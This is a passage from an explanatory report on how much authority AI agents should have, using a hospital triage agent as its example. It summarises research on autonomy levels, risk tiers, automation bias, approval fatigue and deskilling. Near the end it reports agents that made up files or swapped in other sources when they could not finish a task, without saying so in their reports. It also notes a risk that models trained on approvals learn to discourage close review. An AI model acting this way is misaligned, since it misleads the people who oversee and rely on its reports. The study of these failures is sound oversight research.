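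The approver role is harder to classify. The user consents to consequential actions, but Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. The agent is tool-like only if people have listed those actions in advance. Even then, an approver who receives too many requests may stop reading them.

The boundary may also affect who is liable for mistakes. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, proposes that liability move from users towards developers as users lose control. A nurse who had one minute to veto each change to the queue would then have a good argument against taking all the blame.

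### Autonomy, reach and permission

An agent with a lot of autonomy may still be unable to do much. Feng and colleagues describe one that runs calculations all day without supervision but can use only a calculator. Another agent might have access to dozens of systems but ask permission before every step.

An agent's reach is what it can access and change. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, call this "agency" and divide it into five levels. At the first level, the agent works only with text that someone gives it. At the second, it can use safe local programs, and at the third, it can read outside sources. At the fourth, it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as a draft note, and at the fifth, it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as a payment or a final submission. The same model can be at the third level in one department and the fifth in another,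 depending on what its login allows.

Read-only access can still be risky. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, a report by the US standards institute NIST on a workshop of about 140 experts, sorts function calls by whether they can change anything and whether the agent works in a trusted environment. An agent that only reads the open web is read-only but works with untrusted material, and a web page may contain text that the model treats as an instruction. The triage agent could have the same problem with a letter that a patient brings in. Read-only access would protect the hospital's records, but the letter could still distort the ranking.

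*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil gives each agent two ratings. A capability level from C1 to C5 records what the agent can do, and an allowed level from A1 to A5 records how much of that it is permitted to do. The capability level sets the upper limit for the allowed level, which reviewers then lower until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, where an employee starts every task, the team has to redesign the system.

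ExxonMobil sets the authority of both agents in the paper one level below their capability. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do the whole job alone (C4), but a supervisor approves the important repairs (A3) because a badly chosen one can corrupt other data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can carry out tasks (C3), but the company lets it only advise (A2) because engineers can't check its conclusions against a known right answer, and choosing the wrong part is hard to reverse once the part is down a well.

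Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent will operate. Testers would first run the agent with no user, then gradually add help until it passed. An agent that passes alone counts as level 5, the observer level. But this test measures how much help the agent needs, which is closer to capability than to permission. A very able agent that always asks before acting would get the wrong certificate, so testers would also have to check whether the agent asks.

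The hospital should limit the agent's access to what its policy permits. If the policy forbids the agent to request scans but its login allows it, the hospital is relying on the model to follow the policy. Removing that access prevents the agent from requesting scans whatever the model does.

### Risk tiers

Some organisations give each agent a risk tier before they discuss individual actions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on up to twelve dimensions, including autonomy, system reach, reversibility and data sensitivity. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest tier, as does the observer level of autonomy. Averaging the scores would hide a high score on one dimension. The framework's typical decision-support system scores 17 points over twelve dimensions, an average of only 1.42. A person makes every decision,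 but the system is still in the highest tier because it may handle medical or financial records, which gives it a 3 for data sensitivity.

The triage agent would be in the same tier whether it only suggested an order for the queue or requested scans by itself. The hospital can therefore use the tier to decide how much testing and monitoring to require, but not how much authority to give the agent.

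Scores also depend on who assigns them. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as able to make purchases and payments, and their scoring guide lists full authority over transactions as a 3. Yet they give their own example of a transaction agent a 1 for authority to act, the score for read-only or advisory systems, and it ends up in the middle tier. They call the example scores illustrative and acknowledge that users may interpret the guide differently. A hospital could have two people score each agent separately and discuss any scores that differ.

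### Why approval does not make an action reversible

Safin and Balta point out that whether an action can be reversed depends on the action, not on who authorises it. If the triage agent proposes 200 scans a week, 10 of them unnecessary, and a doctor who reviews them catches 8 of those, two patients still have an unnecessary scan. The doctor's review makes such mistakes rarer, but it can't undo those patients' exposure to radiation.

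Software can delay when an agent's action becomes irreversible. With "write staging", the agent creates a draft, and the real record changes only when someone confirms it. For example, a scan request can wait as a draft until a doctor signs it. Staff can still cancel the signed request, but only until the scan starts.

It isn't always obvious whether an action is reversible. One of Safin and Balta's examples is a public-sector agent that sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right office. They count the emails as reversible because a person at the other end can correct a mistake. That is true for a misdirected receipt, but if the agent sends a medical letter to the wrong office, forwarding it doesn't undo the disclosure to the staff who read it.

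The triage queue has a similar problem. A change to the queue can do lasting harm even though anyone can restore the old order in a second. If the agent moves a patient with internal bleeding down the list and nobody notices for 40 minutes, restoring the order won't recover the lost time. How much authority to give the agent therefore depends on whether someone is likely to notice a mistake before it does harm.

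### Setting authority action by action

A hospital can combine these points with the agent's decision process and transparency in six steps:

1. List the agent's actions separately, such as reading a record, drafting a ranking, changing the queue and requesting a scan.
2. For each action, write down the worst harm that a mistake could plausibly do and how long staff would have to notice and undo it. If the harm is serious and the time is short, a person decides first.
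3. Compare the time a person needs to decide with the time before a delay does harm. If the person can't decide soon enough, look for a smaller, reversible action that the agent can take in the meantime.
4. Check that the person can judge the output in that time, using evidence other than the agent's word. If not, approval is only a formality. The hospital then has to supply better evidence, find someone who can judge the output, or keep the agent away from that action.
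5. Use the agent's decision process to limit any exceptions. It may be safe to let a thoroughly tested fixed rule act alone where mistakes do little harm, but a language model that chooses its own steps shouldn't take consequential actions alone.
6. Start with the lowest level at which the agent is useful, and raise it only when test results justify the change.

The last step reverses ExxonMobil's order, in which reviewers start at the agent's limit and work down. Both methods could lead to the same level, but reviewers who work down need a reason to restrict the agent, so a risk they overlook leaves it with too much authority. Starting at the lowest level makes an oversight more likely to leave the agent with too little authority, which is usually the safer mistake for triage.

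### The triage agent in two settings

In the first setting, the agent helps order the queue. In the second, its supplier proposes that it also request head scans by itself for patients who may be having a stroke.

| | Changing the queue | Requesting a head scan |
|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible harm | An urgent patient waits too long | Needless radiation, a reaction to injected dye, or a busy scanner when someone else needs it |
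| Can staff undo it? | The order, yes; the lost time, no | Yes, until the scan starts |
| Time for a person to decide | A minute or two | A few minutes, because a stroke destroys brain tissue quickly |
| Who can judge the output | The nurse, by examining the patient | A doctor, by examining the patient |
| Highest level for the action | 5: the change waits for the nurse | 5: the request waits for the doctor |
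| What the agent may do alone | Raise an alarm | Call the doctor and briefly hold a place at the scanner |

The nurse should decide who moves up the queue. If the agent moved flagged patients to the front by itself, the 90 it wrongly flags each week would go ahead of the 10 urgent ones it misses. A false alarm sends the nurse on a short walk but moves nobody down the queue, so the hospital could let the agent raise alarms without asking, as long as there are few enough for staff to answer.

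The supplier has a reasonable case for automatic scans, since a doctor may be busy while a patient's brain is short of blood. But most of the delay comes from finding a doctor and a free scanner, and the agent can help with both without scanning anyone. It can call the doctor, prepare the request and hold the next place at the scanner for five minutes. The hold has to expire automatically because another patient may need the scanner. If the doctor doesn't reply within two minutes, the agent calls another, and it never treats silence as consent.

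The result could be different for an X-ray of an injured ankle, which involves a very small dose of radiation. The hospital might let a fixed rule request one for any patient who can't put weight on the foot. The agent would no longer be a tool when it takes that action, and the hospital should record this in its policy as a deliberate exception.

### The dispute over keeping AI as a tool

Some researchers would apply similar limits to AI in general. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the online essay Keep The Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that governments should prevent the development of systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once, and encourage "Tool AI" instead. This term covers more than tool-like agents. For example, a bot that bids in auctions by itself counts as Tool AI because it can do nothing else.

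To keep people in control, Aguirre requires that they make the important decisions themselves and that, where a system acts alone, its makers guarantee limits on what it can do. A guarantee means a numerical estimate of how likely failure is and a reason to believe it, as engineers already provide in other safety-critical fields. Mathematical proofs could provide that reason, but at present they work only for fairly short programs and simple properties. They could therefore cover a short piece of code that stops an agent from changing the queue without a nurse's confirmation long before they could cover the language model.

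Aguirre thinks Tool AI could provide almost everything people want from AI. Medical researchers with powerful tools could make rapid progress, and people can build more autonomous systems later if these offer something extra and people know how to build them safely. Aguirre concedes that cures for some diseases would take longer and considers this a real downside. Patients who die in the meantime get nothing from a later cure, so the argument for waiting depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Aguirre also says only that society could "maybe" manage Tool AI, because criminals could misuse it and many people could still lose their jobs.

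*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* starts from present-day products. It sets out five levels by how much of the program the model controls, from a model that only produces text to one that writes and runs new code. It then examines how moving up the levels affects values such as accuracy, safety and privacy. For example, a wrong answer can lead to further mistakes in an agent that takes many steps, unlike in a model that only produces text. The paper concludes that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

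The paper is a reasoned review and does not measure accidents at each level of autonomy. It finds that some benefits also grow with autonomy. The ban is narrower than the title suggests, covering only systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, so a coding agent confined to a protected container might be allowed. The ban would also miss some dangerous systems. For example, a program in which a model picks between two branches is only at the second level, but one branch could cancel a patient's operation.

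The main practical objection is that competition rewards autonomy. If an agent handles 200 requests a day and an employee spends three minutes approving each one, the approvals take ten hours of staff time. A rival that skips them has lower costs and faster service. Aguirre agrees that races between companies and countries push towards AI that nobody controls, so the proposal relies on governments rather than on restraint by developers. Feng and colleagues note that benchmarks also favour autonomy, because most measure how accurately an agent completes tasks alone and give no credit for asking a good question.

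This objection is a prediction about what developers will build, and it does not show that a particular buyer would be better off with more autonomy. ExxonMobil would also save labour by letting its agents work alone, but it restricted both of the agents in its paper because mistakes would be expensive or dangerous. The company chose these two examples itself, but they show that commercial pressure can favour restraint when errors harm the buyer. The pressure is more worrying when errors harm someone else, like the benefits claimant whose rent money stops.

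Feng and colleagues suggest that people can make the result worse, because a user who is given information too complex to understand may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. They offer no data, so a hospital would have to show that this happens in its own task before removing the person.

Rebensky and colleagues tested a related idea, that people should treat agents as teammates instead of tools. In a simulation, 41 participants each worked with four drones that searched for soldiers along several routes. For each soldier the drones found, someone had to decide whether it was a friend, an enemy or neutral. At the end, participants chose a route without enemies for a supply convoy. Everyone completed a five-minute mission under each of four conditions:

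- In "manual", the drones found soldiers, and the participant classified them.
- In "advice", the drones also suggested a classification, which the participant had to enter.
- In "consent", the drones filled in the classification, and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- In "veto", the drones classified the soldiers themselves, and the participant could change the result afterwards.

The drones missed two soldiers and misclassified two in each mission, apart from the manual one, in which they classified nobody.

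| Condition | Level of autonomy | Correctly identified | Stress score | Workload score | Wrong route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | 84.3% | 10.1 | 61.2 | 4 of 41 |
| Advice | 4 | 85.0% | 10.6 | 60.8 | 0 of 41 |
| Consent | 5 | 89.1% | 7.4 | 54.0 | 1 of 41 |
| Veto | 7 | 88.5% | 8.0 | 52.6 | 2 of 41 |

Participants identified more soldiers correctly, with less stress and a lower workload, under consent and veto than under the other two conditions. These differences were statistically significant, but those between consent and veto were not. More of the drones' misclassifications went uncorrected as the drones' autonomy increased, with the most under veto. There were too few wrong routes to show much, since even a difference of four to none could easily be chance.

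Rebensky and colleagues favour consent, in which the agent prepares each answer and a person confirms it. Despite the paper's title, the agent is still a tool under this arrangement. Letting the drones decide did not measurably improve accuracy. The study is a limited guide for hospitals because more than half the participants had never flown a drone, the missions were short, and the researchers excluded six people with unusual scores for trust or distrust, who may have been the ones who relied on the drones most or least.

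The difference between advice and consent matters most for the triage agent. The drones gave the same information under both, but consent added a pre-filled answer. With it, accuracy rose by four percentage points and the work felt easier. A hospital could likewise show the nurse a suggested place in the queue or fill it in for the nurse to confirm. Judging by the drone results, filling it in would save effort, but the nurse might also let more of the agent's mistakes through.

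## How people decide when an agent advises them

Giving the nurse the final say protects patients only if the nurse overrules the agent when it is wrong. Psychologists knew long before language models existed that people can fail to do this. In Rebensky and colleagues' drone missions, people let more of the drones' mistakes through as the drones took over more of the work.

### The irony of automation

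*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is about people who supervise automated industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when it fails. But operators who no longer do the work lose practice and know less about the current state of the plant, so they are poorly prepared to take over. Bainbridge also doubted that anyone could watch well for rare faults, because even motivated people struggle to concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.

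The more reliable an agent is, the harder it is for people to catch its mistakes. A nurse gets regular practice at spotting an agent's mistakes if it is wrong in one case in five, but almost none if it is wrong in one case in 500. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* calls this the "automation conundrum".

Bainbridge's argument involves both attention, which can fade within an hour, and skill, which fades over months. The evidence for the loss of attention is much better.

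### What people do with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast scans. The radiologists saw a suggested rating beside each scan and believed it came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

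| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All of them could see the scan, so they had the evidence to reject a wrong suggestion. Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of these scans wrong. The drop may not be the same size in a real product, since few products would start with a perfect run and then be wrong 30% of the time.

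People can still be misled by an agent's errors after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the model's own recommendations. The other half got recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of participants chose to look at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

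The trial had no group without advice, so some of the 14-point difference may be help that the second group missed rather than harm from the errors. A simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals did compare both correct and wrong advice with a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises the study as finding that correct advice made a correct decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), while wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline.

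Doctors make some of the same mistakes as the agent even when they haven't seen its advice. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) accounted for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened to every consultation but showed the doctor possible diagnoses in only some of them.

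When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 55.8% of consultations, while doctors who couldn't see it agreed with it in 38.8%. Automation bias therefore accounts for at most the 17-point difference, which could be due to chance because there were so few consultations. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without. However, the doctors without it weren't allowed to look anything up, as they normally would, and Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, took part in the study.

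### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

A hospital that compares nurses working with an agent to nurses working alone will usually find that the agent helps. But it may also find that a nurse and agent together do no better than the agent alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) made both comparisons using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

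The results are expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the pair averaged 2.3 points lower.

| People with AI, compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
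| The better of the two, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, when choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, when creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The results varied greatly between experiments and depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same screen layout and an AI that was right 73% of the time in both tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at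 a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong.

A good agent is hard to improve on because few of its recommendations are wrong. The triage agent is right about 900 patients in 1,000 and wrong about 100. If the nurse overturns 5% of its correct recommendations, she adds 45 errors, so she has to correct more than 45 of the 100 wrong ones to do better than the agent alone. If the agent is right in a share *a* of cases, the nurse's rate of correcting wrong advice has to be more than *a* / (1 − *a*) times her rate of overturning right advice. That is nine times for an agent that is 90% accurate and 2.7 times for one that is 73% accurate.

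This calculation treats all errors as equal, but in triage some errors are worse than others. If the nurse finds 8 of the 10 urgent patients the agent missed and wrongly moves up 60 others, accuracy falls from 90% to 84.8%, but the department is probably safer. A hospital may also need a person in charge for legal or ethical reasons, and then the useful comparison is between the person with the agent and the person alone.

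The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled are also fairly old. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so AI alone now outperforms people at more tasks, and people's involvement tended to lower the score on such tasks. A trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, already showed this pattern. Fifty US doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour, with or without access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it, so the doctors who had access missed most of the benefit it could have given them.

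The doctors in this trial seem to have used too little of the model's advice, while those in Pakistan accepted too much. Both groups had trouble telling good advice from bad. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. A hospital that only urges its nurses to be more sceptical may replace one kind of error with the other.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 140 studies from 2015 to 2025, most of which reported benefits for clinicians working with AI. The studies defined effectiveness in different ways and mostly measured short-term performance on a task, so a reported benefit does not necessarily mean that the clinician and AI together did better than the AI alone, or that patients had better outcomes.

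### Learning when to trust the agent

People can't learn when an agent is wrong if nobody tells them. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked what participants had a chance to learn in the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions with no practice round. Only 10 of the 74 papers had any condition in which participants found out the right answer after each decision.

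When participants got both explanations and this feedback, the pair tended to beat the better of the two (g = +0.30), although the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, the pair did clearly worse (g = −0.31). Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can check over time whether convincing explanations come with correct answers.

This comparison is between different experiments, none of which varied the feedback itself, so something else about them might explain the difference. The idea does fit three studies with data on each decision. Participants gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when the task gave them informative signals.

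Jobs differ a lot in how much feedback they provide. A triage nurse can find out within hours what happened to a patient the agent flagged, if someone passes on the diagnosis. A judge who follows a program's advice to keep someone in jail never learns whether that person would have offended if released, so the judge could use the program for 20 years without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

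### What transparency does for the user

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with and without explanations, or between those that did and did not show the AI's confidence, although suppliers often say that a nurse who can see the agent's reasons will know when to overrule it. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments, mostly on military vehicles, aircraft and other safety-critical systems. They were more optimistic than Vaccaro's team, but the effect depended on what the user had to do.

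| User's task | Experiments | Effect of showing more about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the agent's proposals | 6 | Mostly better decisions, with no added workload; mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise the agent and step in when needed | 5 | Mostly better awareness and performance, often with less workload |
| Only watch | 6 | No clear pattern |

The triage nurse's task belongs in the first row. In three of the experiments in that row, people accepted more of the agent's right proposals and rejected more of its wrong ones when they saw more of its reasoning. A fourth found no effect. Only one of the six experiments measured situation awareness, and its two methods of measurement gave conflicting results.

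In two experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators, displays that showed the automation's activity beside each component reduced workload and sped up responses. In a third, where a single agent ran much of the plant and the extra information appeared on separate screens, operators noticed fewer faults and made fewer checks, possibly because they had to watch both the plant and the agent. In another experiment, airline pilots who saw more of the system's reasoning did less checking of its proposed landing sites, which saves time if the proposals are good but is worrying if they are not.

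Most of this research used students or members of the public, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Participants in the proposal tasks could usually check each plan against clear criteria, such as fuel or flying time, which may be why they gained more than people in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. A reason such as "this plan uses the least fuel" is easy to check, while a reason for calling a hotel review fake may only make the answer sound better.

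An agent's explanations can do harm. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's advice. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise warns that explanations sometimes increase clinicians' trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more to a program when its output is harder to verify.

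Information about an agent's reliability seems to affect people's decisions differently from information about its reasons. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which a simulated heartbeat showed drivers of an automated car how certain the system was. These drivers took over significantly faster before a collision than drivers without the heartbeat. The paper also describes an experiment with a simulated swarm of drones, in which people who trusted the agent because it was usually right rejected less of its advice overall, while people who trusted it because they saw how it worked made more correct rejections.

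*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a recent trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI each assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and an accuracy score for each recommendation, which the researchers calculated from ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light gave doctors a reason to look again at particular cases, which a general warning cannot do, but it would fail on any mistake that the other three models shared.

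### Long records, repeated approvals and plans

Nearly all these experiments tested a single piece of advice at a time. An agent that works through many steps gives its user much more to check. Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers, who ran agents for between a few minutes and more than 19 hours. Three neuroscientists said they typically needed two hours or more to make sense of the results. Several researchers had built their own aids, such as a graph linking each task to the instruction that led to it. They could ask the agent for a summary, but a summary helps only if the reader already knows which decisions to ask about.

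Some agents instead ask for permission as they go. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This is weak evidence that they approve carelessly, because most requests are probably harmless. If 10 requests in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

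A better test is to show people commands that are known to be dangerous and count how many they block. Hyrax, a company that reported on Anthropic's data, describes a test in which human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did not get worse as the session went on.

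Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it used these data to justify making automatic approval the default, and testers may care less than developers whose own files are at risk. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is what we would expect from approval fatigue, and even the initial 17% was poor. The classifier also let 116 dangerous commands through.

The number of requests therefore matters a lot. If the triage agent made five function calls for each of 1,000 patients a week and asked the nurse to approve every call, the nurse would face more than 700 requests a day. Nearly all would be harmless requests to read a record. By the time the agent asked to do something important, the nurse would probably have stopped reading them.

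Experienced users of Claude Code often stop approving individual steps. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong, although The Decoder describes the increase as small. These users may have found a better way to supervise, or they may have grown tired of approving each step. We can't tell which from interruption rates alone, because they don't show how many mistakes went unnoticed.

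People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual requests. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. A plan is short, and it comes before the work starts, when changing course takes little effort. But a plan is only a statement of what the agent intends to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

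Agents do not always follow their plans, and this may not be clear from their reports. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which agents that could not complete a task substituted other sources for missing ones or made up files. The triage agent might propose to "check blood results, then rank all waiting patients", find the laboratory system down, and rank everyone without the results. A nurse who had approved the plan could reasonably think the agent had checked them.

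### Whether people lose their skills

Bainbridge's slower process is harder to study, because researchers have to measure how well people work without the machine before and after they use it. The best-known attempt is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

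*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 1,443 examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The examinations were done by 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% afterwards on the days they worked without it.

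A fall of 6 percentage points within three months would be alarming if the software caused it. But the patients differed somewhat between the two periods, and adjusting for known differences can't account for unknown ones. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

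A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
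|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they were about as likely to find a polyp at the end as at the start. The experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage.

The Polish study estimated an odds ratio of 0.69, where 1 means no change. The Norwegian study estimated 1.03 for inexperienced doctors (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34) and 0.93 for experienced ones (0.76 to 1.12). The Norwegian results are therefore consistent with a small loss of skill, but hardly with one as large as the Polish study suggested.

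The Norwegian trial is somewhat better evidence because it was planned in advance and followed the same doctors throughout. It isn't conclusive, since three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage. The studies also used different software and counted different things. In Poland the doctors still had the software on other days and may have relaxed when it was off, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it at all. If that explains the difference in results, the Polish doctors had lost some vigilance but not their skill, and they could presumably regain vigilance faster than they could regain skill.

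Neither study provides much evidence about people who never learned the work without AI. Even the doctors classed as inexperienced in the Norwegian trial had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. A nurse who has used the triage agent since the first day of training may not be able to triage patients without it.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, writing that "Oversight degrades the overseer." People who let an agent do the work get less practice at it and have to review more output than they can follow. They start to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting an answer because it is fluent or contains citations. Developers may then make the problem worse by training a model on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the model learns to produce confident summaries that discourage a closer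 look.

The paper answers three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. The second is that better displays will solve the problem. They agree that displays help, but say that reading them takes attention that tired users no longer have. The third is that well-aligned AI won't need supervision. They answer that nobody has shown this yet, and that a model trained on inattentive people's ratings may learn to please them instead.

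The test with dangerous commands supports the claim about fatigue within a session. The claim that skill declines over months has weaker support, since the two colonoscopy studies disagree. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that is little evidence about whether a trained nurse would miss a wrong recommendation. The training loop is plausible, and they present it only as a potential problem. To test the whole argument, researchers would have to spend months tracking how many errors people catch when they supervise agents.

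Some results also support the objection that people adapt. Participants in the studies Berger and colleagues examined got better at using an AI when they could see how its advice turned out. Automation bias doesn't appear everywhere, either. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial that compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two apart, so the doctors had probably not just copied the chatbot's assessments. The comparison can't show what they would have done with a seriously wrong assessment.

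Supervising an agent doesn't have to wear people down, but it probably will if their job is to approve a long stream of mostly harmless requests without ever hearing how they turned out. Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to agent design and working routines, so they don't regard the decline as inevitable.

### Green's criticism of laws that rely on a human check

Many rules assume that a person will catch the machine's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty programs, because an agency can point to the official who has the final say. When something goes wrong, that official takes the blame instead of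 the agency and the supplier.

Green's first point fits much of the evidence. The radiologists had the scans, the training and full authority to reject the suggestions, but most still accepted wrong ones. A law that only required a radiologist to make the final decision would not have changed the results of that experiment.

But human checks sometimes work. In the experiments where people were better than the AI, the two together usually did better than either alone. Military and aviation participants with clear criteria often rejected more bad proposals when they could see the reasons for them. A triage nurse who examines each patient has independent evidence that a clerk reading a risk score lacks. Many of these policies wrongly treat the nurse and the clerk alike, as if anyone with the authority to overrule a program could do it well.

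To address this, Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public had a chance to review that case. This process would be slow for a minor program, and small agencies might struggle to produce the evidence. But it seems proportionate for a program that can stop someone's rent money or leave a patient waiting.

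A hospital could hold itself to the same standard without waiting for a law. For the triage agent, it would need evidence that nurses reject false alarms, and it would also need to know how often nurses still identify urgent patients the agent misses.

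## Requirements for an agent used as a tool

For nurses to catch the agent's mistakes, the hospital has to write down what it expects of the supplier, the software and its own staff. A requirement such as "The agent shall support human oversight" is useless in a contract because no test could show that the agent had failed to meet it. Each requirement here therefore has a pass-or-fail test. The numbers are examples for the triage department, and a real hospital should choose its own before testing starts.

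### Nine requirements for the agent

| Requirement | Wording | The agent passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | The agent ranks adults who walk in. It gives no recommendation for children or ambulance patients. | It gives none for any of 300 records from excluded patients |
| Fewest permissions | The agent's login can read the listed records and write drafts, and can do nothing else. | A tester who uses that login fails at every forbidden action, such as changing the queue or requesting a scan |
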